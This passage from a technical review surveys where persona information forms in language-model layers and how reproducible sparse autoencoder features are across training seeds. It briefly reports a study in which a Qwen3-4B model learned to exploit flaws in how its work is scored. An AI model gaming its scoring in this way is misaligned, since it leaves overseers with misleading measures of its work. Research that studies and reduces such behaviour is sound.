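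The control would also help explain why the divergence rises with depth. The model has 20 more layers to attend to the persona text again and correct the error after a replacement at layer 6, but only eight after one at layer 18. The divergence could therefore rise even if the interaction stayed the same size.

A low divergence for the task-only vector could mean either that the persona information hadn't arrived or that it had arrived but later layers could replace it. Inserting the persona prompt's vector into a neutral prompt at each layer would help separate these explanations, because a neutral prompt has no persona text from which later layers could recover the information. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design for cues about a user's identity, copying the last token's vector into a neutral prompt one layer at a time.

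Other evidence suggests that much of the persona information arrives late. In the study by Danilov and colleagues, the last separator token before the reply accounted for 18 of the filtered features at layer 9, 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22. That token is in nearly the same position as Xu's last prompt token, in a newer Gemma model.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) traced more directly how persona information moves through a model. Poonia and Jain gave the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B multiple-choice questions with personas such as "good student" or "Asian student". They then took questions that the model answered correctly under one persona and wrongly under another, and copied the output of single components from the correct run into the wrong one. The MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention sublayers in layers 9 to 11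 had the largest effects. In the first MLP layer, copying the output at the persona word alone worked almost as well as copying it at every token. It therefore seems that the early MLPs build up information at the persona word, and attention just past the middle of the model carries it to other tokens. Xu's divergences become large at a similar relative depth, between layers 14 and 18 of 26.

By contrast, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found clear persona information near the end of a prompt at layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts listed up to 128 statements by one of three personas, followed by the cue "Another statement about myself:". They averaged vectors from other statements to get a direction for each persona, then described the vector at the cue as a mixture of the three, with weights that add up to 1.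 Each persona had a weight of one third when the prompt contained no statements, and the correct persona's weight rose to 0.95 with 128 statements.

So persona information can reach a token late in the prompt by an early layer, at least after a long series of examples. But these prompts all ended with the same cue, so the persona was the main difference between them. The weights show which persona the vector points towards, but not how large the persona's part of the vector is or whether later layers use it. Yan and colleagues describe their evidence from pretrained models as observational.

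### Early, middle or late?

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, place personas in much later layers. They gave three 32-layer models statements that express a personality trait, an ethical theory or a political view, such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much". At each layer, they compared the last token's vectors for statements that fit a persona with those for statements that don't. The two groups of vectors were furthest apart in layers 20 to 31.

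The distance between the groups' centres is a poor measure of how separation changes with depth, because the residual stream's vectors also grow longer from layer to layer. For five personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this distance rose from about 0.4 at layer 1 to about 27 at layer 31. Cintas and colleagues also report the silhouette score, which compares how close each point is to its own group and to the other one, and doesn't depend on scale. It is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones. The score was between 0.50 and 0.64 at layer 1 and between 0.79 and 0.81 at layer 31, so the groups become more distinct with depth, but much of the separation is already present at layer 1. The model only read these statements and didn't play the persona, so the persona was the content of the text rather than the context of a task.

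In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged the residual stream over the answer tokens. They subtracted the average for fully played roles from the average for the default Assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. It closely resembles the main direction along which the roles differ, with a cosine similarity above 0.60 at every layer.

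"The Assistant Axis" mostly analyzes the middle layer, but that layer was chosen in advance, so the choice isn't evidence of where personas form. The paper's best evidence on depth comes from an intervention that stops the model from moving too far from the Assistant along the axis. The intervention best balanced preventing harmful answers with preserving ability at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and at layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These layers are good places to control a persona, though the model may have formed it earlier.

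The averaging also hides any combination of persona and task. Each role's vector averages over answers to many questions, so effects specific to one role and one question largely cancel out. The result resembles Xu's persona effect without the interaction.

Two intervention experiments suggest that a persona combines with the task in the middle layers. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer as a terse nurse. As it answered, they changed the stored keys and values, which the model uses to attend to earlier tokens, by inserting ones from an answer written as an anxious programming student. Inserting them in layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of the student's marker phrases per 100 words, in text with fairly normal vocabulary. Layers 1 to 8 produced almost none,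 and layers 21 to 31 produced 10.5, in highly repetitive text. The experiment covers one pair of personas, one user message and ten samples per condition. The inserted keys and values also came from words already written as the student, so they carried more than the persona.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar band in Qwen3-4B after the model learned in training to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. Restoring the original model's vectors at one of layers 11 to 19 reduced this behaviour, but doing so at earlier or later layers did not.

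| Study | Model | Position | Main result on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danilov and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | between turns, "you" and "I" | persona features multiply between layers 9 and 17 of 34 |
| Xu | Gemma 2 2B | last prompt token | removing the interaction matters from about layer 14 of 26 |
| Poonia and Jain | Llama 3.2 1B | all tokens, and the persona word | attention uses the persona at layers 9 to 11 of 16 |
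| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | stored keys and values | layers 9 to 20 of 32 transfer a persona in coherent text |
| Yan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | cue after many statements | persona identifiable at layer 6 of 32 |
| Cintas and colleagues | three models, 7B to 8B | last token of a statement | greatest distance at layers 20 to 31 of 32 |
| Lu and colleagues | three models, 27B to 70B | average over the answer | control works best about 70% to 90% of the way through |

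The studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A model can represent a persona in early layers at the words that describe it, pass it around the middle layers to the tokens that produce the answer, and express it more distinctly in later layers. That order fits all seven studies, though none of them followed a persona through all three stages in one model. Changing only the token position measured can shift the apparent depth by many layers. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train SAEs on the average vector of a whole turn, partly because persona signals can be spread over many tokens.

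A general growth in differences between vectors probably doesn't fully explain the changes in persona directions either. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared how persona directions and ordinary vectors change across the layers of a Qwen and a Llama model. In Llama, the layers where persona directions changed most showed no comparable change in the ordinary vectors.

### Does the interaction depend on the task?

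Only Xu measured an interaction between persona and task at several depths, but two other studies suggest that personas do more than add a fixed vector. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model is playing, and that these changes correspond to differences in how steering works. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found that persona-related neurons are concentrated in the middle layers and that their distribution shifts with the topic of the question.

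Yan and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of rolls of a biased die. In another, each symbol depended on the one before it, according to a hidden table of probabilities. The die or the table corresponds to the task, and the current symbol is the input. They measured how much of the variation between average vectors came from an interaction between task and input.

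For the dice, the interaction never exceeded about 1% at any of the six layers. For the hidden tables, it was below 0.1% at the first layer, 12.5% at the fourth and 51% at the last. This difference makes sense because once the die is identified, the current roll doesn't help predict the next one, so the model has nothing to combine. With a hidden table, the next symbol depends jointly on the table and the current symbol, so the model has to combine them before predicting it.

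Personas and tasks may vary in the same way. A chef's persona might only add some vocabulary to a comment on economic policy, while an engineer's could change which flaws the model identifies in a software design. In Xu's larger experiment, the median divergence at layer 14 ranged from 0.14 to 0.39 for most of the eight personas, with a few pairs much higher. Xu didn't determine which combinations interact most, so the depth at which persona and task combine may differ between pairs.

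## Would another training run find the same features?

An SAE at layer 9 and an SAE at layer 10 describe different layers, but they also come from different training runs, so some apparent splits and merges could be due to the training runs alone. To measure how many, researchers can train two SAEs on the same layer with the same data and settings, changing only the seed, the random starting point of training. The language model's vectors are then identical, so any disagreement comes from the SAEs.

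### A baseline for matches between layers

A feature can lack a match at the next layer just because SAE training varies between runs, so the raw match rate can make the model's changes look larger than they are. Suppose 450 of the 1,000 features in a layer-9 dictionary have a match at layer 10, but only 600 have a match when researchers retrain the layer-9 SAE with a new seed and apply the same matching rule. If the layer-10 SAE is about as reproducible, we could expect only about 600 matches even if layer 10 changed nothing. The observed 450 is 75% of that, so the share of features the model dropped or changed is probably closer to 25% than to the 55% without a match.

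Training more SAEs gives a better estimate. Say 500 of the features reappear in almost every run, and the other 500 each reappear in about one run in five, which again makes 600 matches on average. If 420 of the reproducible features and 30 of the others have a match at layer 10, then 84% of the reproducible features persisted and 16% changed. The other 500 provide little evidence of change, because most of them would probably have lacked a match even in another run at the same layer.

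This baseline assumes that the SAEs at the two layers also started from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that Google DeepMind's team used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. SAEs of equal width should then start with the same random directions at every layer, and where several solutions are equally good, SAEs at neighbouring layers may converge on the same one. Paulo and Belrose think the good matches that Balagansky and colleagues found probably depend on the shared seed. The Gemma flow graphs of Laptev and colleagues could depend on it too. To check, researchers could retrain the SAE at one of the two layers with a new seed and count how many matches remain.

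### How many features do two runs share?

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then found the best one-to-one pairing between the two SAEs' features twice, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

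By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs, so the low percentages aren't just an effect of where the threshold falls.

Seven more runs on Pythia brought the total to nine SAEs, but about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. The trend suggested that this share would level off above zero with more runs. Features that only one run finds can still be meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well when it fired. Its assigned partner in the SAE it was compared with had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

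Wider dictionaries and SAEs with more features active per token shared a smaller proportion of their features across training runs. Longer training increased the overlap. So the wide dictionaries that can represent a specific combination of task and context are also the hardest to reproduce.

### How two runs can choose different axes for one plane

Two SAEs can have no features in common and still reconstruct the same part of the vector equally well. Suppose a model's vectors point in all directions within a plane. One training run learns features at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another learns features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct any vector in the plane from the two directions nearest to it, even though firing strengths can't be negative.

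Run A rebuilds a vector of length 1 at 30° as 1.15 times its 0° feature direction plus 0.58 times its 120° feature direction. Run B rebuilds the same vector as 1.15 times its 60° feature direction plus 0.58 times its 300° feature direction. If the vectors are spread evenly around the plane, the two runs have the same average loss, and only the seed determines which solution an SAE finds.

The closest directions from the two runs are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and no features match at a threshold of 0.7. If run A were the SAE at layer 9 and run B the one at layer 10, a researcher would record three disappearances and three new features, although the plane hadn't changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would instead produce three apparent splits and three apparent merges, because each earlier feature would link to two later ones and each later feature to two earlier ones.

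*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, from June 2026, provides evidence that something like this happens in real SAEs. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated how likely each of its features was to reappear:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a direction at cosine} \ge 0.7 \text{ to } d_i}{95}$$

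A feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half the features were stable and about a tenth unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but only to about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features mostly respond to the surface form of text, such as words that start with "wr". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely the unstable features fire.

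The individual directions changed between runs, but they occupied much the same region. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE did almost as well on another. An artificial dataset showed how this could arise. Of its 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and reappeared in nearly every run, while the other 20 shared a plane and reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

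The real subspace, however, is much larger than a plane. By an entropy-based measure, the unstable features spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Any fixed subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59% of a random vector's squared length, so one run's subspace would explain much of another run's features even by chance. The researchers say that a shared subspace is a possible mechanism and may not explain every unstable feature.

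They also compared neighbouring layers, and stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match at the next layer. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. Seed dependence should therefore exaggerate turnover most in the earlier layers. It probably can't explain why Balcells and colleagues found more turnover in GPT-2's later layers, though they used SAEs of a different design.

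### Can researchers train for consistency?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that SAEs can be far more consistent than these results suggest, and that researchers should measure consistency routinely. Their score pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one, as SAE Match does, then averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs.

They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M's residual stream and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80. This doesn't mean the runs shared 80% of their features, because 0.80 could also be the average of 70% of pairs with a cosine of 1 and 30% with a cosine of 0.33. The score also isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because they required the encoder weights to agree as well and used a wider dictionary on a different part of the model.

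Matched features with higher cosine similarity tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated how closely their labels agreed on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. The features that fired most often were also more consistent between runs, with an average similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the rarest.

Song and colleagues support their case with a uniqueness theorem. Suppose every vector is a sum of $K$ features, and no two such sums give the same vector. Then any two dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct enough examples, using $K$ features for each, must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. Real SAEs don't meet these conditions, because their reconstructions are imperfect and the model probably represents more concepts than the dictionary can hold. In artificial data with 800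 true features and only 80 dictionary entries, the consistency score fell to 0.60. Having too many entries also lowered the score. With 160 entries for 80 true features, each run recovered the true features well (0.95), but two runs agreed less with each other (0.77) because they used the extra entries differently.

Researchers disagree about which design is the most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, and so did *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, from which these figures come:

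| SAE design | Features active per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |

The conflict may be partly because the ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues had many features that rarely fired. These have low similarities, which pull down an average over the whole dictionary. The models and the ways of choosing settings also differed, so the ranking remains unsettled. On GPT-2, at least, ReLU's stability came with worse reconstruction.

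Pooling several runs may avoid that trade-off. The GPT-2 researchers collected features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used those that recurred most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the vectors almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features.

Song and colleagues want papers to report a consistency score, broken down by how often features fire, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. A plausible label doesn't show that a feature will reappear in other runs. When the GPT-2 team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still received labels that predicted their firing well, but few of those features reappeared in other runs.

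### What counts as the same feature?

The seed studies all compare weights, but two features could also count as the same because they fire together or have the same effect on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues, who proved that direction and firing can disagree completely, also worked out how both relate to effects. If the rest of the model were linear, then

$$\text{similarity of effects} = \text{similarity of firing} \times \cos(Jd_i,\, Jd_k)$$

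where $J$ is the matrix that turns a change in the residual stream into a change in the output. A cosine is never above 1, so two features can't have more similar effects than firing patterns. Later layers of a real model aren't linear, and the equation is then only an approximation for small changes.

Their own criterion uses optimal transport to divide up each feature's energy. They tested it on SAEs trained with different seeds for four small language models. In TinyStories-1M, two features from different runs both fired most on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the calculation assigned 98.75% of the first feature's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's energy. The first feature is almost entirely part of the second, which also covers a good deal else.

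The answer can depend on the text used for the comparison. The average disagreement between the same five TinyStories-1M SAEs was 2.6% greater on family stories than on animal stories. With ten seeds in each of the three larger models, the researchers found no clear difference between the topics. However, weak and rare features contributed more than their share of the disagreement. The features that together held the lowest 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement, while those that held the top 50% accounted for 16% to 29%.

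### Does removing a matched feature have the same effect?

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matched features by their effects. Li ablated a feature from one SAE, separately ablated its partner from an SAE with another seed, and compared the two changes in the output. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

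summed over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the changes is at most half as large as the first change. The experiment used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors, so the exact rates may not carry over to language models.

| Encoder and layer | Matched pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | How many of these failed |
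|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

The two cosines compare the decoder directions and the encoder weights, as in Paulo and Belrose's rule. No pair below 0.7 on either cosine passed, but between 11% and 41% of pairs above 0.7 on both failed. When Li shuffled the partners among the trained features, no pair passed, so a match does carry information about effects.

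We can see why 0.7 is too low by comparing what the two features add at their own layer. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ the similarity of their firing, and $r$ the strength of the second relative to the first. The error at that layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

The error can't fall below $1 - (c\rho)^2$, even with the most favourable strength. If $c$ is 0.7 and the features fire identically, the error is at least 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25. To get below that limit, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. When Li fitted thresholds to predict which pairs would pass, the best cut-off for decoder similarity was 0.96. Predictions based on the layer error made 23 to 34 mistakes in 2,560 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for the two cosines.

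A pair could fail because the second SAE had split the feature into several parts. Li therefore also tried to reproduce the feature's contribution with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features. This raised the number of passes only slightly, from 304 to 345 in the hardest case and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the easiest, so clean splits can't explain most of the failures.

### How absorption imitates a split

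Absorption can make two SAEs disagree even when both reconstruct the vector perfectly. Chanin describes absorption as a general feature not firing where a more specific one does. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not fire on "short" when the SAE also has a feature for that word.

Let $f_1$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ its direction for "short", at right angles and both of length 1. On the word "short", the vector is $f_1 + f_2$. An SAE with one feature for each direction would need both, with a total firing strength of 2. Suppose instead that the encoder weights of the S feature are $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the decoder vector of the "short" feature is $f_2 + \delta f_1$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1. The S feature now fires at only $1 - \delta$, and the reconstruction is still exact:

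$$(1 - \delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The total strength has fallen to $2 - \delta$, so a penalty on firing strength favours full absorption. If 20% of tokens contain only the general concept and 5% contain both, the average total drops from 0.30 to 0.25. (Many SAEs keep decoder vectors at length 1. The "short" feature would then fire at 1.41 by itself, which is still less than 2.)

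Chanin found this pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3. Feature 6510 fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Feature 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's is, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing feature 1085 sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing it had almost no effect after Chanin took the "starts with S" part out of the feature's direction.

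Now suppose the SAE at layer 9 has no absorption and the one at layer 10 does. The S feature at layer 9 fires on 200 tokens, of which 20 are the word "short". The S feature at layer 10 fires on only the other 180.

| Layer 9 feature | Layer 10 feature | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| starts with S | starts with S | 180/200 = 0.9 | 180/180 = 1 |
| starts with S | "short" | 20/200 = 0.1 | 20/20 = 1 |
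| "short" | "short" | 20/20 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 |

The first two rows look like a clean split, since both necessities are 1 and the sufficiencies add up to 1. The third row shows that "short" already had its own feature at layer 9, so no new feature has branched off. A researcher who looked only at the S feature's successors would miss this, and the check fails if the layer-9 dictionary has no feature for "short". If absorption occurred at layer 9 but not at layer 10, the same numbers would look like an OR merge.

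Optimal transport represents absorption in a similar way. In an idealised model with just these features, Suvorikova and colleagues show that the specific feature receives the general feature's absorbed energy and all the energy of its own predecessor. If the features fired with equal strength, 90% of the general feature's energy here would go to the later S feature and 10% to "short".

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin tested, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate had no obvious pattern across layers, so we can't assume that neighbouring dictionaries have the same gaps. Chanin's test doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to another token.

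A JSON feature is also more general than a conjunctive feature for capital-city questions in JSON, which should fire only where the JSON feature does. If the layer-10 SAE absorbs JSON into the conjunctive feature, the JSON feature stops firing on those questions, even though the residual stream still contains the ordinary JSON direction. The model would then seem to have replaced the format feature with a combination at layer 10. Removing the JSON part from the conjunctive feature's direction before ablating it, as Chanin did with "short", would show how much of the feature's effect comes from the format alone.

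### Is there a correct set of features to find?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs do not reliably meet any of the three conditions for a canonical list of features: that it is unique, that it is complete, and that its features don't break down further. If a model had such a list, better training might eventually recover it, and matching features across layers would be a question of accuracy.

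One test of completeness moved features between SAEs of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. If adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing information that the feature carries. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. Larger SAEs had features of both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete. Some features in the larger SAEs also resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that they combine those smaller-SAE features.

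To test whether features break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It decomposed a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Leask and colleagues blame the pressure for sparsity, which rewards a large SAE for learning combinations as single features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes independently, an SAE with nine features could learn one for each pair, such as "blue square". They don't know whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

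Song and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for canonical features. Every training run could learn the same nine combinations and score perfectly on consistency, even though "blue square" combines a color and a shape. Similarly, a conjunctive feature for capital-city questions in JSON that reappears with new seeds isn't an accident of one run, but the SAE may still have created it to activate one feature instead of two. A narrower dictionary at the same layer offers a partial check. If it has separate features for the question and for JSON, and together they reconstruct the vector just as well, the extra width probably produced the conjunctive feature. A conjunctive feature that appears at layer 10 but not at layer 9, across several seeds and dictionary sizes, would be stronger evidence that the model itself combines the two.

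## Does a match show that one feature causes the other?

A match between a feature at layer 9 and one at layer 10 doesn't show that the first causes the second. Matching methods measure only whether the features point the same way and fire on the same tokens. To find out whether removing the earlier feature changes the later one, and whether the model uses that link to produce its output, researchers also have to intervene on the model.

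| Claim | Test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They point the same way | compare decoder directions | they may never fire together |
| They fire together | compare firing over many tokens | something else may drive both |
| Removing the earlier one changes the later one | ablate the earlier feature and rerun the model | the output may not depend on the later feature |
| The model uses the link to produce its output | ablate the earlier feature, restore the later one, and see how much of the output recovers | the result may hold only for the prompts tested |

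A claim lower in the table can be true even if the claims above it are false, so a search that starts from similar features will miss some causes.

### A common cause and a joint cause

Suppose an early layer responds to the word "JSON" by adding two directions to the residual stream, (1, 0, 0) for data formats and (0, 1, 0) for programming. In a sample of text where the two topics nearly always occur together, a data-format feature at layer 9 and a programming feature at layer 10 will be highly correlated. But removing the data-format feature only changes the vector from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and the programming feature fires as before, because the word "JSON" causes both features rather than the first causing the second.

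Two features can also share a direction without one causing the other. If attention at layer 10 copies the JSON direction from the instruction again, the layer-10 feature can point the same way as the layer-9 feature and fire with it, but still fire when the layer-9 feature is removed.

Two features can also jointly cause a third that points in a different direction from both. Let $q$ be the strength of a capital-city feature along (1, 0, 0) and $j$ the strength of a JSON feature along (0, 1, 0). A neuron in the next MLP computes $\text{ReLU}(q + j - 1)$ and writes the result along (0, 0, 1). When both features have strength 1, the neuron outputs 1, and when only one is active it outputs 0. A later feature that reads (0, 0, 1) is therefore conjunctive. Removing either cause switches it off, but its cosine similarity to both is 0. If each cause fires on 100 tokens and both fire together on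 10 of them, the later feature's correlation with each is only about 0.32.

Even if removing one feature weakens the other, that doesn't show that the model's output depends on the link between them. Suppose removing the JSON feature lowers the probability of an opening curly bracket from 90% to 30%. If researchers remove it again but hold the conjunctive feature at its original strength, and the probability recovers to 80%, then most of the effect passes through the conjunctive feature. If the probability stays at 30%, the effect passes through some other route.

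None of the matching studies ran this test. Balcells et al. and Laptev et al. removed earlier features and recorded the later ones, but did not measure the link's effect on the output. Li compared effects on the output, but only for features from different seeds at the same layer. Kaneko et al. removed the one, two, four or eight strongest features at a layer and measured the change in the model's predictions. This shows that those features matter, but not which links carry their influence.

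### Linking three features at a time

Droste, Adriano and colleagues looked for joint causes in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They searched for triples of a state feature $s$ in the residual stream before a layer, an update feature $u$ in that layer's MLP output, and a target feature $t$ in the residual stream after the layer.

This form is better than a list of pairs for studying where context and content combine. For example, the residual stream might already contain a feature for capital-city questions when the MLP adds an update related to JSON. A target feature might then fire on capital-city questions in JSON, and it doesn't have to resemble either of the other features.

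In their main experiment, Droste and colleagues studied the step from layer 7 to layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained three TopK SAEs, each with 33,024 features and 100 active per token, and ran the model on 20 million tokens. To measure how the MLP changed each target feature, they encoded the layer-8 vector with and without the MLP's output. On each token, they kept the triples of state, update and target features with the largest product of state strength, update strength and change in the target. They then dropped triples whose features fired together too few times, which cut the candidates from about 199 million to 262,735.

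They ranked the triples with an interaction score:

$$\frac{E[t \mid s,u] - E[t \mid s] - E[t \mid u] + E[t]}{\text{std}(t)}$$

Here $E[t \mid s,u]$ is the target's average strength on tokens where $s$ and $u$ both fire, $E[t]$ is its average over all tokens, and $\text{std}(t)$ is its standard deviation. Suppose $s$ and $u$ each fire on 1% of tokens and together on 0.1%. If the target has strength 10 when both fire and 0 otherwise, the numerator is $10 - 1 - 1 + 0.01 = 8.01$. If it has strength 10 whenever $u$ fires and 0 otherwise, the numerator is $10 - 1 - 10 + 0.1 = -0.9$.

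The score can miss a real dependence. If the state feature switches on the update, and the update never fires without it, then $E[t \mid s,u]$ equals $E[t \mid u]$. The numerator is then $E[t] - E[t \mid s]$, which is negative whenever the target is stronger on average when $s$ is active.

The ablation test looks at tokens where $s$ and $u$ both fire. Droste and colleagues subtracted the update feature's contribution from the MLP output, rebuilt the layer-8 vector and encoded it again. If $\tilde t$ is the target's new strength, the ablation score is

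$$A_z = \frac{E[t \mid s,u] - E[\tilde t \mid s,u]}{\text{std}(t)}$$

They called an effect strong if $A_z$ was at least 2 in either direction. They also checked Gemma 3 4B with Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, but tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
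| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.7 | 33,550 (88.0%) | 6,506 (53.6%) |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.4 | 23,677 (62.1%) | 2,291 (18.9%) |

The two cosines compare the target's decoder direction with those of the state and update features. In Pythia, requiring at least one of them to reach 0.7 would miss 88.0% of the strong effects. However, of the 3,211 triples whose update and target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples.

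Decoder directions did better in Gemma. The 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between update and target included 68.2% of the strong effects, compared with 13.8% when triples were ranked by the cosine between state and target. Droste and colleagues treat the Gemma result as qualified support because they tested a selected part of the list.

### How strong is a "strong" effect?

Two standard deviations sounds like a demanding threshold, but for a rare feature it can be a small change. Consider a feature that fires at strength 10 on 1% of tokens and is silent on the rest. Over all tokens, its standard deviation is

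$$10\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.995$$

A drop from 10 to 8 is then more than two standard deviations. In Pythia, 100 of 33,024 features are active per token, so the average feature fires on about 0.3% of tokens. If that feature always fired at the same strength, a drop of about 11% would be two standard deviations.

Droste and colleagues don't state which tokens they used to calculate the standard deviation, but one of their results suggests that they included tokens where the feature doesn't fire. In a smaller experiment, they removed the state feature and measured the effect on the update feature. The effect was at least two standard deviations in 3,765 of 4,096 pairs (91.9%), and the median was 40.6 standard deviations. If they had used only tokens where the update feature fires, a drop as large as the median would require its firing strength to vary by less than about 2.5% of its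 average, which is implausible.

There is a bigger problem with using the main test as evidence of joint causes. It removes only the update feature and then encodes the vector at the same layer, so no later part of the language model runs. Before TopK selects the active features, the target's encoder output changes by exactly

$$-\,a_u\,(e_t \cdot d_u)$$

where $a_u$ is the update's strength, $d_u$ its decoder direction and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The state feature doesn't appear in this expression. It only determines which tokens enter the average.

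An update can therefore have a low cosine with its target and still affect it strongly, without any interaction. Suppose $a_u$ is 8 and $e_t \cdot d_u$ is 0.25. If the target's encoder and decoder vectors are the same, with length 1, the cosine between update and target is only 0.25. But removing the update lowers the target's encoder output by 2, which is enough to strongly affect the feature in the example above. The 88.0% is good evidence that a cosine threshold misses many links of this kind, but it isn't evidence that 88.0% of the links are conjunctions.

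The evidence for joint dependence comes mostly from the interaction score, which is correlational. In Pythia, the researchers tested all 38,125 filtered triples regardless of rank, and they don't report how many had a high score. They also didn't include a control that removes an unrelated update of similar strength.

The smaller experiment is more relevant to how the model combines information, because the state feature's influence has to pass through the MLP, where the language model's own conjunction would form. The layer-8 residual stream is the sum of the earlier stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Given those three vectors, a target feature can require both $s$ and $u$ only because the SAE has a threshold or limits how many features fire. A better test would use two state features, one for the task and one for the context, and measure an update feature with neither removed,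 with each removed alone and with both removed. In the earlier example, the four results would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an interaction of 1.

### A perfect match that never fires

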